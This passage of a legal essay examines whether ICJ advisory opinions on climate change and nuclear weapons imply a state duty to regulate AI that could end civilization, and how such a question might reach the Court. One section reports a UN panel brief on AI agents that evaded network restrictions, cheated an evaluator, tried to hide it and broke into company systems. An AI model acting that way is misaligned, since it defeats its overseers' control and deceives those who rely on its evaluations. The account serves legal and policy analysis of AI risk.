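The Court found that causation matters only for reparation, so a state can break the law without anyone proving damage. An injured state that wants compensation must show that climate change contributed to the event that harmed it, and how far the damage can be attributed to the state it is suing. Science can often establish the first, while the second depends on the facts of each case. The Court rejected some participants' claim that a link between one state's conduct and another's losses was impossible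 to prove, and others' request that it presume the link.

The distinction between breach and reparation is especially important for a threat of extinction, because compensation would be worthless afterwards. The obligations to perform the duty and to stop breaching it apply before any harm occurs. The Court also held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states (an *erga omnes* obligation). An uninjured state can therefore demand that another state stop its breach, though it cannot claim reparation for itself (paragraph 443).

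A claimant would still need another state's consent to bring a case against that state at the Court. In *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*, written for the Carnegie Endowment nine months after the opinion, Tabak (2026) found that concrete policy advances had been limited.

### Asking for a ban and asking for care

The two opinions differ so much partly because the General Assembly asked different kinds of question. For the 1996 opinion, it asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was permitted, so the judges looked for a prohibition, and missing facts about possible exceptions prevented a definite answer. In the climate case, nobody claimed that emitting greenhouse gases was illegal in itself. The judges asked how much care a state must take with a lawful activity, and uncertainty about the facts could raise or lower that standard without preventing an answer.

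The 2025 approach also avoids the dispute over the *Lotus* presumption, because even a government that benefits from the presumption may have to keep its companies from seriously harming other countries. Self-defence, which limited the effect of environmental law in 1996, did not arise in the climate proceedings.

The 2025 approach is easier for opponents of dangerous AI to use because they can seek licensing, inspection and risk assessment without a finding that the technology is illegal. But it does not directly give them a ban, and the Court did not say that states must prohibit fossil fuels. An advocate could still argue that a government must stop an activity if no available safeguard would reduce an extreme risk to an acceptable level, because it must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid the harm. That seems a fair application of the standard, but a court would need strong evidence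 before accepting it.

### How far the duty extends to AI

The most serious obstacle to applying the opinion to AI is that the Court described a duty to prevent harm to the environment. That duty would cover some catastrophes that AI might cause. If an AI system helped release an engineered disease, a lawyer could rely on the Court's view that the environment includes the "very health of human beings". The duty would be a poor fit if the system disabled power grids and banks, or helped a small group seize control of other countries.

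Supporters of a wider duty can point out that the Court derived the environmental rule from the broader *Corfu Channel* principle, which concerns the rights of other states generally. Critics object that this turns a sentence from a case about mines into a duty covering every human activity. The critics have the stronger argument about existing law, because the environmental duty also rests on decades of declarations, treaties and state practice, and few comparable sources exist for AI. But a court that wanted to extend the duty would have respectable authority for doing so.

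Scholars had argued for duties of this kind before the opinion. In *Handle with Care*, a chapter drafted in 2021, Coco and Dias (2023) examined due diligence obligations in the use of AI. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to be developed or deployed on their territory. This includes taking care to protect companies and individuals abroad. The 2025 opinion strengthens this argument by analogy but does not settle it.

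Luo (2026) sets the dispute aside and asks how governments would fulfil such a duty "where applicable". He proposes regulating the companies that supply computing power, because they can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Their obligations would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what is known about it and how much control the supplier has. This resembles the Court's approach, and the proposal would give governments practical steps to take before experts agree on the danger. It would work less well against developers that owned their data centres, unless the same rules applied to them.

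Scientific disagreement also makes the climate opinion harder to apply to AI. The Court could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments had accepted for decades as the best available science. Nothing comparable establishes how likely AI is to end civilization, and the "stringent" climate standard depended on an established risk. But in paragraph 294 the Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". According to a commentary on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, this makes precaution part of the general duty of due diligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), published four months before the opinion, used the tribunal's link between precaution and due diligence to argue that states must regulate AI because it might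 cause human extinction.

The Court's agreement helps that argument, although both courts were discussing the environment. Paragraph 283 may help as much, because it requires states to seek the information they need to assess a risk. If the duty covers AI, a government could not use expert disagreement to justify never investigating. It could more plausibly use it to justify requiring tests and reports from developers before it considers a ban.

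The remaining difference, that climate change was already causing harm in 2025, matters least in law. The duty applies to a risk of harm even if no harm has occurred yet (paragraph 274). The existing damage mainly made the danger easier to prove.

In one respect, the customary duty would suit AI better than the right to life does, because it is owed to other states and concerns harm beyond a state's own borders. The United States denies that the Covenant protects people outside its territory, and the Court declined in 2025 to settle exactly when human rights treaties apply abroad. Human rights law remains useful within the developer's own country, where the customary duty would offer less protection. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) describes the spread of states' climate obligations across so many areas of law as one of the opinion's most profound findings. A lawyer arguing for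 AI regulation would also have to combine several areas of law, since the environmental duty covers only some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

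## The argument that states must already regulate AI that could end humanity

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, combine environmental and human rights law in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which the *Michigan Journal of International Law* published in 2025. They conclude that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. Their argument has four steps:

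1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against a serious or irreversible threat.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies, and this obligation includes precaution.
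4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, even though nobody can show how likely extinction is.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely heavily on General Comment 36, but only on its general paragraphs about threats to life and its passage on the environment. They do not use paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, and never cite the Court's 1996 opinion. The opinion could have helped their argument, because the Court thought the power to destroy civilization should affect how judges apply existing rules. But it would also have made their argument harder, because the Court left governments to judge the risk of nuclear escalation for themselves and said that a weapon needs no prior authorisation. Anyone who wants AI developers to prove that their systems are safe has to explain why developers should carry a burden that the Court did not put on nuclear powers.

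### A risk that nobody can measure

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden worry that people could lose control of a system more intelligent than themselves, and that its goals might not match what people want. If both happened, nobody could correct the mistake. They do not claim that extinction is likely. They cite a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, more than a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey does not show how such a catastrophe would happen or how likely it is.

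Druzin, Boute and Ramsden accept that scientists dispute whether AI threatens human survival at all, but argue that the precautionary principle applies anyway. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Someone therefore has to establish that a threat exists before states can no longer use uncertainty about it as an excuse for inaction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden think the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to establish this.

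The test must require more than a nonzero risk, because almost any new technology poses one. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes that would destroy the earth. The judges said that even for a disaster of that size, she had to show at least a hypothetically conceivable link between the experiments and the harm. Warnings about AI would probably meet this low standard, since researchers can describe how a system might escape control. International judges have asked for somewhat more, "plausible indications of potential risks", and an argument for regulating AI is safer if it relies on that standard than on a nonzero risk.

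### Whether precaution is law or policy

Precaution entered international law in the 1980s through environmental agreements. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization agreement that lets states adopt provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. European Union courts also apply precaution to health and consumer safety.

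Their own footnotes contain much of the case against this step. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who believes that precaution obliges states to act, concluded in 2007 that under general international law it applied only to the environment. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, argued in the 1998 case that precaution was an "approach" and not a rule of customary law.

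The claim that precaution is a general principle still needs evidence. European and American practice does not show that precaution is common to the world's legal systems, and international tribunals disagree about it, which makes it hard to establish as a principle of the international system beyond the environment.

The Court's 2025 climate opinion gives precaution a firmer legal basis than anything Druzin, Boute and Ramsden could cite when they wrote, but only where the duty to prevent harm applies. States are therefore legally bound to take precautions against an AI system that might release a disease or poison a river, but for one that might seize control of governments, precaution is closer to policy than to binding law.

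Lawyers also disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. James Crawford, who dissented in the Marshall Islands cases, wrote that one can read it to mean that precautionary regulation "is justified", which permits states to act but does not oblige them to. Judge Cançado Trindade thought that precaution could also be an obligation to act. The narrower reading could still help a government that faced a trade complaint for banning an AI system from its market. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that states may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

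On the strictest reading, precaution reverses the burden of proof, so whoever wants to carry out a dangerous activity must show that it is safe. Judge Weeramantry defended this in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests, because the party creating a danger often holds the information about it. That is also true of AI companies. The Court declined to reverse the burden in its 2010 judgment on the Uruguayan pulp mill. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, but still recommends that states keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. Nobody fully understands today's most advanced models, so in practice this would come close to a ban.

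### What the right to life would make governments do

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden tie the precautionary principle to the right to life mainly because several courts and committees hear human rights complaints, while no court is dedicated to the principle.

They begin with the ban on arbitrary killing, which binds only states. A state might develop AI for a legitimate purpose such as medical research or defence, but they argue that no purpose could justify losing control of it and causing human extinction. States must therefore try to build respect for the right to life into their systems. If that is technically impossible, states must ask whether their AI programmes are compatible with the right at all. The three come closest here to saying that existing law could forbid an AI project, but this would apply only to projects that a state runs itself.

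Private companies have no direct obligations under human rights law. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden therefore rely on the state's duty to protect people from companies. The European Court of Human Rights has long recognised this duty for dangerous activities, and the Human Rights Committee recognises it in General Comment 36.

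The duty applies even when there is no human attacker. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court held Russia responsible for failing to protect the inhabitants of a town from a mudslide. A government would therefore still have this duty if nobody had ordered an AI system to kill. This is one of the article's better points, because it covers accidental loss of control, which is hard to fit into the law on weapons and war.

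The regulation they describe comes mostly from the European Court's cases:

- Governments must keep assessing the risks of the activity.
- They must have laws covering its licensing, operation, security and supervision.
- They must oblige everyone involved to take practical steps to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger.
- If an AI system kills people without ending humanity, they must investigate, prosecute those responsible and compensate the victims.

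Druzin, Boute and Ramsden add that developers who go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot predict should bear more responsibility, not less. They also derive a duty to cooperate from the MOX plant case, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and Britain in 2001 to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. They leave the form of AI regulation to other scholars, and the European Court lets governments choose their own means.

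That freedom limits what the argument can achieve. A government could license its AI companies, inspect them regularly and still let them try to build superintelligence. This would satisfy the duty if the safeguards worked, but the article gives no standard for judging whether they do.

### Duties to people in other countries

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that a state must also protect people abroad from threats that arise on its territory. They rely on General Comment 36 and on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their borders. They think this clearly applies to AI.

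Other bodies have been more cautious. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people from Portugal had sued their own government and 32 others over climate change. It held that the applicants were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32 states just because those states' emissions affected them. The home state of an AI developer could likewise argue that foreign claimants are outside its jurisdiction. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), the Human Rights Committee accepted that a state may have duties concerning its companies' activities abroad, but it found the complaint inadmissible because the Palestinians who brought it had not sufficiently shown the link between Canada and the harm they alleged.

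The dispute over people abroad matters less for extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people in the developer's own country. Even the United States accepts that the Covenant protects people on American soil. The American government could therefore owe its own residents a duty to regulate, and that regulation would protect everyone else as well. Whether the Covenant protects people abroad would still determine who could bring a complaint and whether a state must prevent a lesser disaster that would spare its own population.

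China has not ratified the Covenant, so Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's case against China would depend on the right to life as customary law. They consider that right customary and universal. Few would deny that the ban on arbitrary killing is both, but it is harder to show that China accepts a customary duty to regulate companies against an uncertain danger.

### Whether extinction is reasonably foreseeable

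Even a state that accepts all of this is obliged to act only against threats to life that are "reasonably foreseeable". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that such a threat need not be imminent, citing *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas. In its 2022 decision on the complaint, the Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away.

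The decision helps them less than they suggest. The Committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because the danger was 10 to 15 years away, which left time to protect or relocate them. In the 1997 case *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland*, the European Court similarly rejected a complaint by people living near a nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.

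Yuval Shany, who prepared General Comment 36, said during the drafting that states must deal with the causes of a threat to life and cannot wait until the last minute. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden take this as support for a general rule of precaution. Shany's statement supports acting early, but a government must still know what threat it is acting against.

Specific warnings have often made a danger foreseeable. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. An expert report had warned of such an explosion two years before it happened. Russian officials had also received warnings before the mudslide in *Budayeva*. A lawyer arguing about AI would therefore want a similar official warning, and something like one has existed since September 2026.

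### The UN panel's warning

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It describes an incident between May and July 2026 involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on the companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research.

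*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says three conditions could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident. The panel finds that stopping the agents this time does not show that humans can reliably control more capable ones.

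The brief also distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment, in passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent. One that pursues a goal its users do not want may become more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing that goal. If better models can make the problem worse, governments could not claim due diligence by leaving companies to build them.

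The panel's caveats matter just as much for the law. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control or predict that one will happen, but it also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. Its immediate lesson is that the people involved had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a government could use this to argue that ordinary security rules would be enough. The brief makes no recommendations, and the version published in September was unedited. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported for the Associated Press that the brief warns of a "slight but real" potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The word "slight" seems inconsistent with the panel's statement that it did not estimate the probability.

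Independent experts disagree about what such incidents mean. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that AI does not seem to have rapidly outgrown human control, and that companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. His first point is about the present, so it does not show that such a loss of control is unforeseeable. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, although he was referring to events in cyberspace.

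Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give one of the more alarmed estimates, a roughly even chance of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The estimate is Paul Christiano's personal judgment, but a government would find it hard to dismiss him as an outsider who does not understand the technology. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency.

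After the brief, a government can hardly claim that it could not foresee AI agents escaping their developers' control again. Foreseeing that an escaped agent might kill people, for example by disabling a hospital's systems, is a further but reasonable step. The foreseeability of extinction is the hardest to establish, because extinction depends on much more capable systems, about which the panel offers no forecast.

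Advocates of regulation do not need to prove all of this at once. The danger of an escaped agent killing a few people is enough to engage the right to life, and the safeguards against it overlap with those against extinction. According to Common Dreams, the brief reported failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and a government could require companies to improve all four. Advocates need the claim about extinction only when they want something that smaller dangers would not justify, such as stopping the development of superintelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make their case harder to prove than necessary by basing the whole duty to regulate on extinction.

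### The objection that caution is also dangerous

Critics of precaution object that it ignores the benefits lost by delaying useful technology. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden discuss several of them, including the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against currently regulating AI for existential risk. He argues that the benefits are certain while experts disagree about the danger, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that precaution would limit innovation and social progress. These critics object to precaution as a policy, while Trouwborst's view that it applies only to the environment more directly challenges the claim that a legal duty exists.

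Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that waiting is risky when the harm cannot be undone. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who spoke for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations and refused to wait for conclusive proof of global warming: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is apt, although the islanders could already point to a physical process that would flood them.

They also answer that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which is different from weighing every cost against every benefit. Suppose two safeguards would reduce the same AI risk equally, but one costs a company $10 million and the other $100 million. A government applying a cost-effectiveness test would choose the cheaper one. If it did a full cost-benefit analysis, it might choose neither, because the value of the risk reduction depends on a probability that nobody knows. This is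 a fair reading of the declaration, but it leaves open how much a government must spend when even the cheapest effective safeguard is very expensive.

Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, wrote in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it "threatens to be paralyzing", since regulating and failing to regulate can both cause harm. But he made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, and proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them. This exception answers critics who rely on his work to oppose AI regulation. His argument is about good policy, however, and a government could accept all of it without thinking that international law requires it to act.

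### What governments and other lawyers have said

Governments' statements give little support to the claim that they already consider themselves bound. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Secretary-General Guterres noted a call for states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The declaration shows concern, but 22 is a small minority of the UN's 193 members. A day later President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reported. A government can reject international control and still regulate companies at home, so the speech does not quite deny the duty that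 Druzin, Boute and Ramsden describe. But it makes it hard to argue that the United States thinks it owes regulation to the rest of the world.

Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore uses many of the same legal materials to argue more modestly that existing law gives governments a reason to agree on new arrangements. He does not claim that the law already contains them. According to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the Centre for International Law's summary of his article in *TIME*, he argues that due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life support the case for coordinated action. He wants a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with an escaped system. His plan covers what happens after control has failed, which the article by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden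 barely discusses.

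## How a question about AI could reach the Court

Governments would find it harder to dismiss the claim that they must already regulate AI if it came from the Court rather than from a few law professors. But the Court cannot choose its own subjects, so a body with the right to ask would first have to put the question to it. Two bodies asked the Court about nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and it answered only one of them.

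### Why the Court turned away the World Health Organization

In May 1993 the World Health Organization's member states asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". On 8 July 1996, the same day it answered the General Assembly, the Court found by eleven votes to three that it could not give the opinion, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

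The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) found that the General Assembly had authorised the World Health Organization to ask for opinions and that its question was a legal one, but that the question did not arise within the scope of the organisation's activities. The Court accepted that the organisation may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity. But those effects, and the measures needed to treat them, are the same whether an attack is legal or illegal. The organisation could therefore do its work without knowing the law, and had no power to ask about it (paragraphs 21 and 22).

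The organisation's best argument was that no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon, so the only useful response was to prevent an attack, and prevention required clear law. The Court answered that the organisation could take only the preventive steps that fell within its own functions. Under what the Court called the "principle of speciality", an international organisation has only the powers that states gave it for a particular purpose, whereas states have general powers. Disarmament and the use of force are matters for the United Nations itself, and the limit on agencies would mean little if any of them could ask about any weapon that might affect its work (paragraph 26). A majority vote among the organisation's members could not give it a power that its constitution did not grant.

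One can doubt the Court's claim that legality makes no difference to health, since a clear ban might make an attack less likely. But the ruling makes it hard for any agency to ask the Court whether civilization-ending AI is lawful. For example, the World Health Organization could prepare for a pandemic designed with AI without knowing whether it was legal to build that AI.

An agency would do better to ask about its own treaties. In 2023 the International Labour Organization (ILO) asked the Court whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike. The World Health Organization might ask what its rules on the spread of disease require of states whose laboratories use AI, though the answer would cover only a small part of the danger from AI.

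### Why the General Assembly got an answer

Some states argued in 1995 that the General Assembly, too, could ask only about its own activities. The International Court of Justice did not need to decide this, because the Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, including disarmament and the development of international law. It did not matter that the Assembly can only make recommendations, or that governments were negotiating about nuclear weapons elsewhere (paragraphs 11 and 12). A question about AI that threatens every state would easily fall within the Charter's scope.

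The Court then gave its reasons for rejecting the other objections. Opponents of an AI request could adapt each of them.

| Objection in 1995 | The Court's reply | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The question is too abstract | The Court advises UN bodies and does not need an actual dispute (paragraph 15) | Nobody has built such a system |
| The request is political | The Assembly decides for itself whether it needs advice, and the Court ignores the history of the request and the size of the majority (paragraph 16) | The sponsors want to hold back American and Chinese companies |
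| An answer could harm negotiations | States disagreed about the effect, and the Court had no way to tell who was right (paragraph 17) | An opinion could upset the talks between Washington and Beijing |
| The judges would be making law | The Court states existing law, though it may have to specify the law's scope and note its general trend (paragraph 18) | No treaty among all states governs AI |

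The last objection is the strongest one against a question about AI. In 1996 the Court replied that the objection assumed there was no relevant law, and even the nuclear powers did not dispute that humanitarian law limited them. No government with a leading AI industry has made a comparable concession about civilian systems. The lack of one would affect how much the judges could say, but the Court treated that as "an entirely different question" from whether to answer at all (paragraph 19).

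The Court's predecessor refused one request, in 1923, because it concerned an existing dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, which was outside the League of Nations and would not take part. The leading AI powers all belong to the United Nations, so they could not make quite the same objection. Sponsors would still be wise to ask about AI in general, because a question about one incident, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, could look like an attempt to settle a dispute without the consent of the state concerned.

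### The campaigns behind the requests

Private citizens began both the nuclear and the climate campaigns. In 1987 Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in New Zealand, wrote to the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand urging them to take the question of nuclear weapons to the Court. In 1992 associations of peace campaigners, doctors and lawyers launched the World Court Project to pursue the idea. The doctors had good contacts in health ministries, which is partly why the first request came from the World Health Organization. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, took the question to the General Assembly in 1993, backed down under pressure from the nuclear powers, and succeeded a year later.

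The campaigners also collected more than three million signed "declarations of public conscience". The words "public conscience" come from the Martens Clause, and the campaigners hoped the judges would treat the signatures as evidence of what the clause requires, but the opinion did not rely on them.

Palau and the Marshall Islands were the first to seek an advisory opinion on climate change, in 2011, but their effort did not lead to a request. Law students at the University of the South Pacific revived the idea in 2019 and persuaded Vanuatu to lead the effort. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, the wider youth campaign was inspired by Palau's attempt. Vanuatu and a group of partner governments negotiated the wording before the Assembly considered it. The Assembly adopted the request without a vote, with 132 states behind it according to Kakoti's *ICJ and the new legal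 framework for climate responsibility*.

The climate campaign is the better model for AI, because the whole Assembly nominally supported its request to the Court, whereas 43 states voted against asking about nuclear weapons. Both campaigns were slow, however. Nine years passed between Evans's letters and the 1996 opinion, and six between the students' proposal and the climate opinion. An AI campaign that began in 2027 and moved as fast as the climate one would get its answer in 2033. The Court can work quickly when it has to. In 2004 it gave its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory seven months after the request. The nuclear opinion took nearly nineteen months, although the Assembly had asked for it "urgently".

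### Who could ask, and with how many votes

The United States and China could each veto a request from the Security Council, which leaves the General Assembly. The University of Aberdeen's *The potential for the World Court to address climate justice* says a simple majority is enough. The Assembly does not count abstentions as votes, so a request can pass with the support of well under half the members. In 2008 the Assembly voted 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions, to ask the Court about Kosovo's declaration of independence.

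Opponents could argue that the request needs a two-thirds majority. Article 18 of the Charter requires two-thirds of those voting for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. The 1994 nuclear request passed with 78 states in favour and 43 against, or 64 per cent of the votes cast, and would have fallen three votes short under that rule. A request is not a recommendation, so a simple majority is probably enough, but sponsors of an AI question would be safer if they won two-thirds of the vote.

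### Two ways to word the question

The General Assembly's 1994 question asked whether something was permitted. A version for AI might read:

> Is the development or use of an artificial intelligence system capable of destroying human civilization in any circumstance permitted under international law?

A clear "no" would be the most powerful answer for opponents of such systems, but they would be unlikely to get it. The word "permitted" would reopen the dispute over the *Lotus* presumption, and the phrase "in any circumstance" would let one plausible exception defeat the ban. The judges would also have to decide which systems are "capable" of ending civilization. Nobody disputed what a nuclear weapon was in 1996, but developers may not know what a new AI model can do until they have tested it. The question also fits private companies badly, since most international law is addressed to states.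 Some governments suggested in 1995 that "permitted" should be replaced with "prohibited". That change would avoid the *Lotus* dispute but leave the other problems.

The climate request asked instead what states must do, and what follows if they fail to do it. An AI question on this pattern might read:

> (a) What are the obligations of States under international law to ensure that people can reliably steer, limit and shut down artificial intelligence systems developed or operated within their jurisdiction or control, so that these systems do not cause serious harm to other States or to present and future generations?
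>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for States that breach these obligations?

The words "steer, limit and shut down" come from the UN scientific panel's definition of loss of control, so the judges would not need to write their own. Because the question refers to "serious harm", they would not have to decide how likely extinction is. The question also covers companies, through the duty of governments to regulate them.

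This wording could draw a bland answer. The Court might say that states must exercise due diligence according to the circumstances, which every government with an AI safety office would claim to be doing already. Sponsors could reduce that risk by adding a third part on whether a state must stop the development of a system that no available safeguard can make acceptably safe. This would raise the question of a ban without asking the judges to find one in a treaty or in custom.

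Sponsors would also have to decide whether to name particular rules. The climate resolution listed treaties and principles for the Court to consider, including the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. If an AI resolution listed that duty, the judges would probably have to say whether it extends beyond the environment. They might say it does not, and governments would then cite the opinion against any wider duty of care.

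### The risks of asking

A divided opinion can leave campaigners worse off than no opinion. Before 1996, opponents of nuclear weapons could say that the weapons were already illegal. Since then, their critics have been able to reply that eleven judges found no comprehensive ban and that the Court would not rule out use in an extreme case of self-defence. An opinion on AI would probably find no specific prohibition, which would give developers a similar reply.

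Burroughs (2026), a lawyer who campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks the 1996 majority held back because it was not ready to declare nuclear deterrence illegal. If he is right, judges become cautious when a ruling would condemn the long-standing security policy of powerful states. No government has long relied on threatening its rivals with superintelligence, so the judges might feel freer to rule on AI. But far more countries use AI than have ever relied on nuclear weapons, and a broad ruling could affect nearly all of them.

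The facts about AI are also in dispute. In paragraph 15 of its 1996 opinion, the Court rejected the objection that the question was too speculative, saying that it did not have to write "scenarios", study types of nuclear weapons, or evaluate complex and controversial scientific information. But a lack of facts was still one reason the judges did not give a definite answer. The same could happen with AI if the question depended on how a future system would behave, which is another reason to ask about governments' duties instead.

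Sponsors could also improve the evidence. The UN sends the Court a dossier of documents with each request, and an AI dossier could include the scientific panel's reports. The panel's first brief gave no probability for a severe loss of control, so the Assembly might ask the panel for a fuller assessment before going to the Court. But that assessment might be out of date by the time the judges used it.

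Another risk is that the most powerful states would ignore the answer. In Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Janina Dill says that powerful states "have thrown out the rule book". When the Court celebrated its anniversary in April 2026, Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of an order from the Court, and an advisory opinion on AI would not even be an order.

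### Where states stood in 2026

The Assembly's votes on AI suggest that a majority could support a request. In February 2026 it appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Two years earlier the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first AI resolution, which passed by consensus (*The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution*). Many of the 117 might still hesitate to go to the Court, because appointing scientists commits a government to much less.

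Countries without large AI companies have a motive to seek an advisory opinion on AI. At the Geneva dialogue in July, Secretary-General Guterres said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to AFP's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026).

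Later that month at the General Assembly, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents, Emmanuel Macron and Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. Aguirre (2026) summarises the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group he leads. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre wanted governments to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work, but he did not suggest going to the Court.

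By December 2026 no state or campaign appears to have publicly proposed asking the Court about civilization-ending AI. The nearest proposals call for other steps. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) reports that in March a group of experts called for a special Assembly session on artificial general intelligence. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, want the Assembly to ask the International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology companies' warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

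Governments have preferred negotiation on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The International Committee of the Red Cross then urged states to use a treaty conference in November 2026 to move towards binding rules. ICRC (2026) cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before the weapons were in wide use.

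Finland and Norway might be natural sponsors of a request because they led the September declaration on human control of AI. However, Finland was among the governments that urged the Court in 1995 not to answer the Assembly's question about nuclear weapons.

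## Three AI scenarios tested against these precedents

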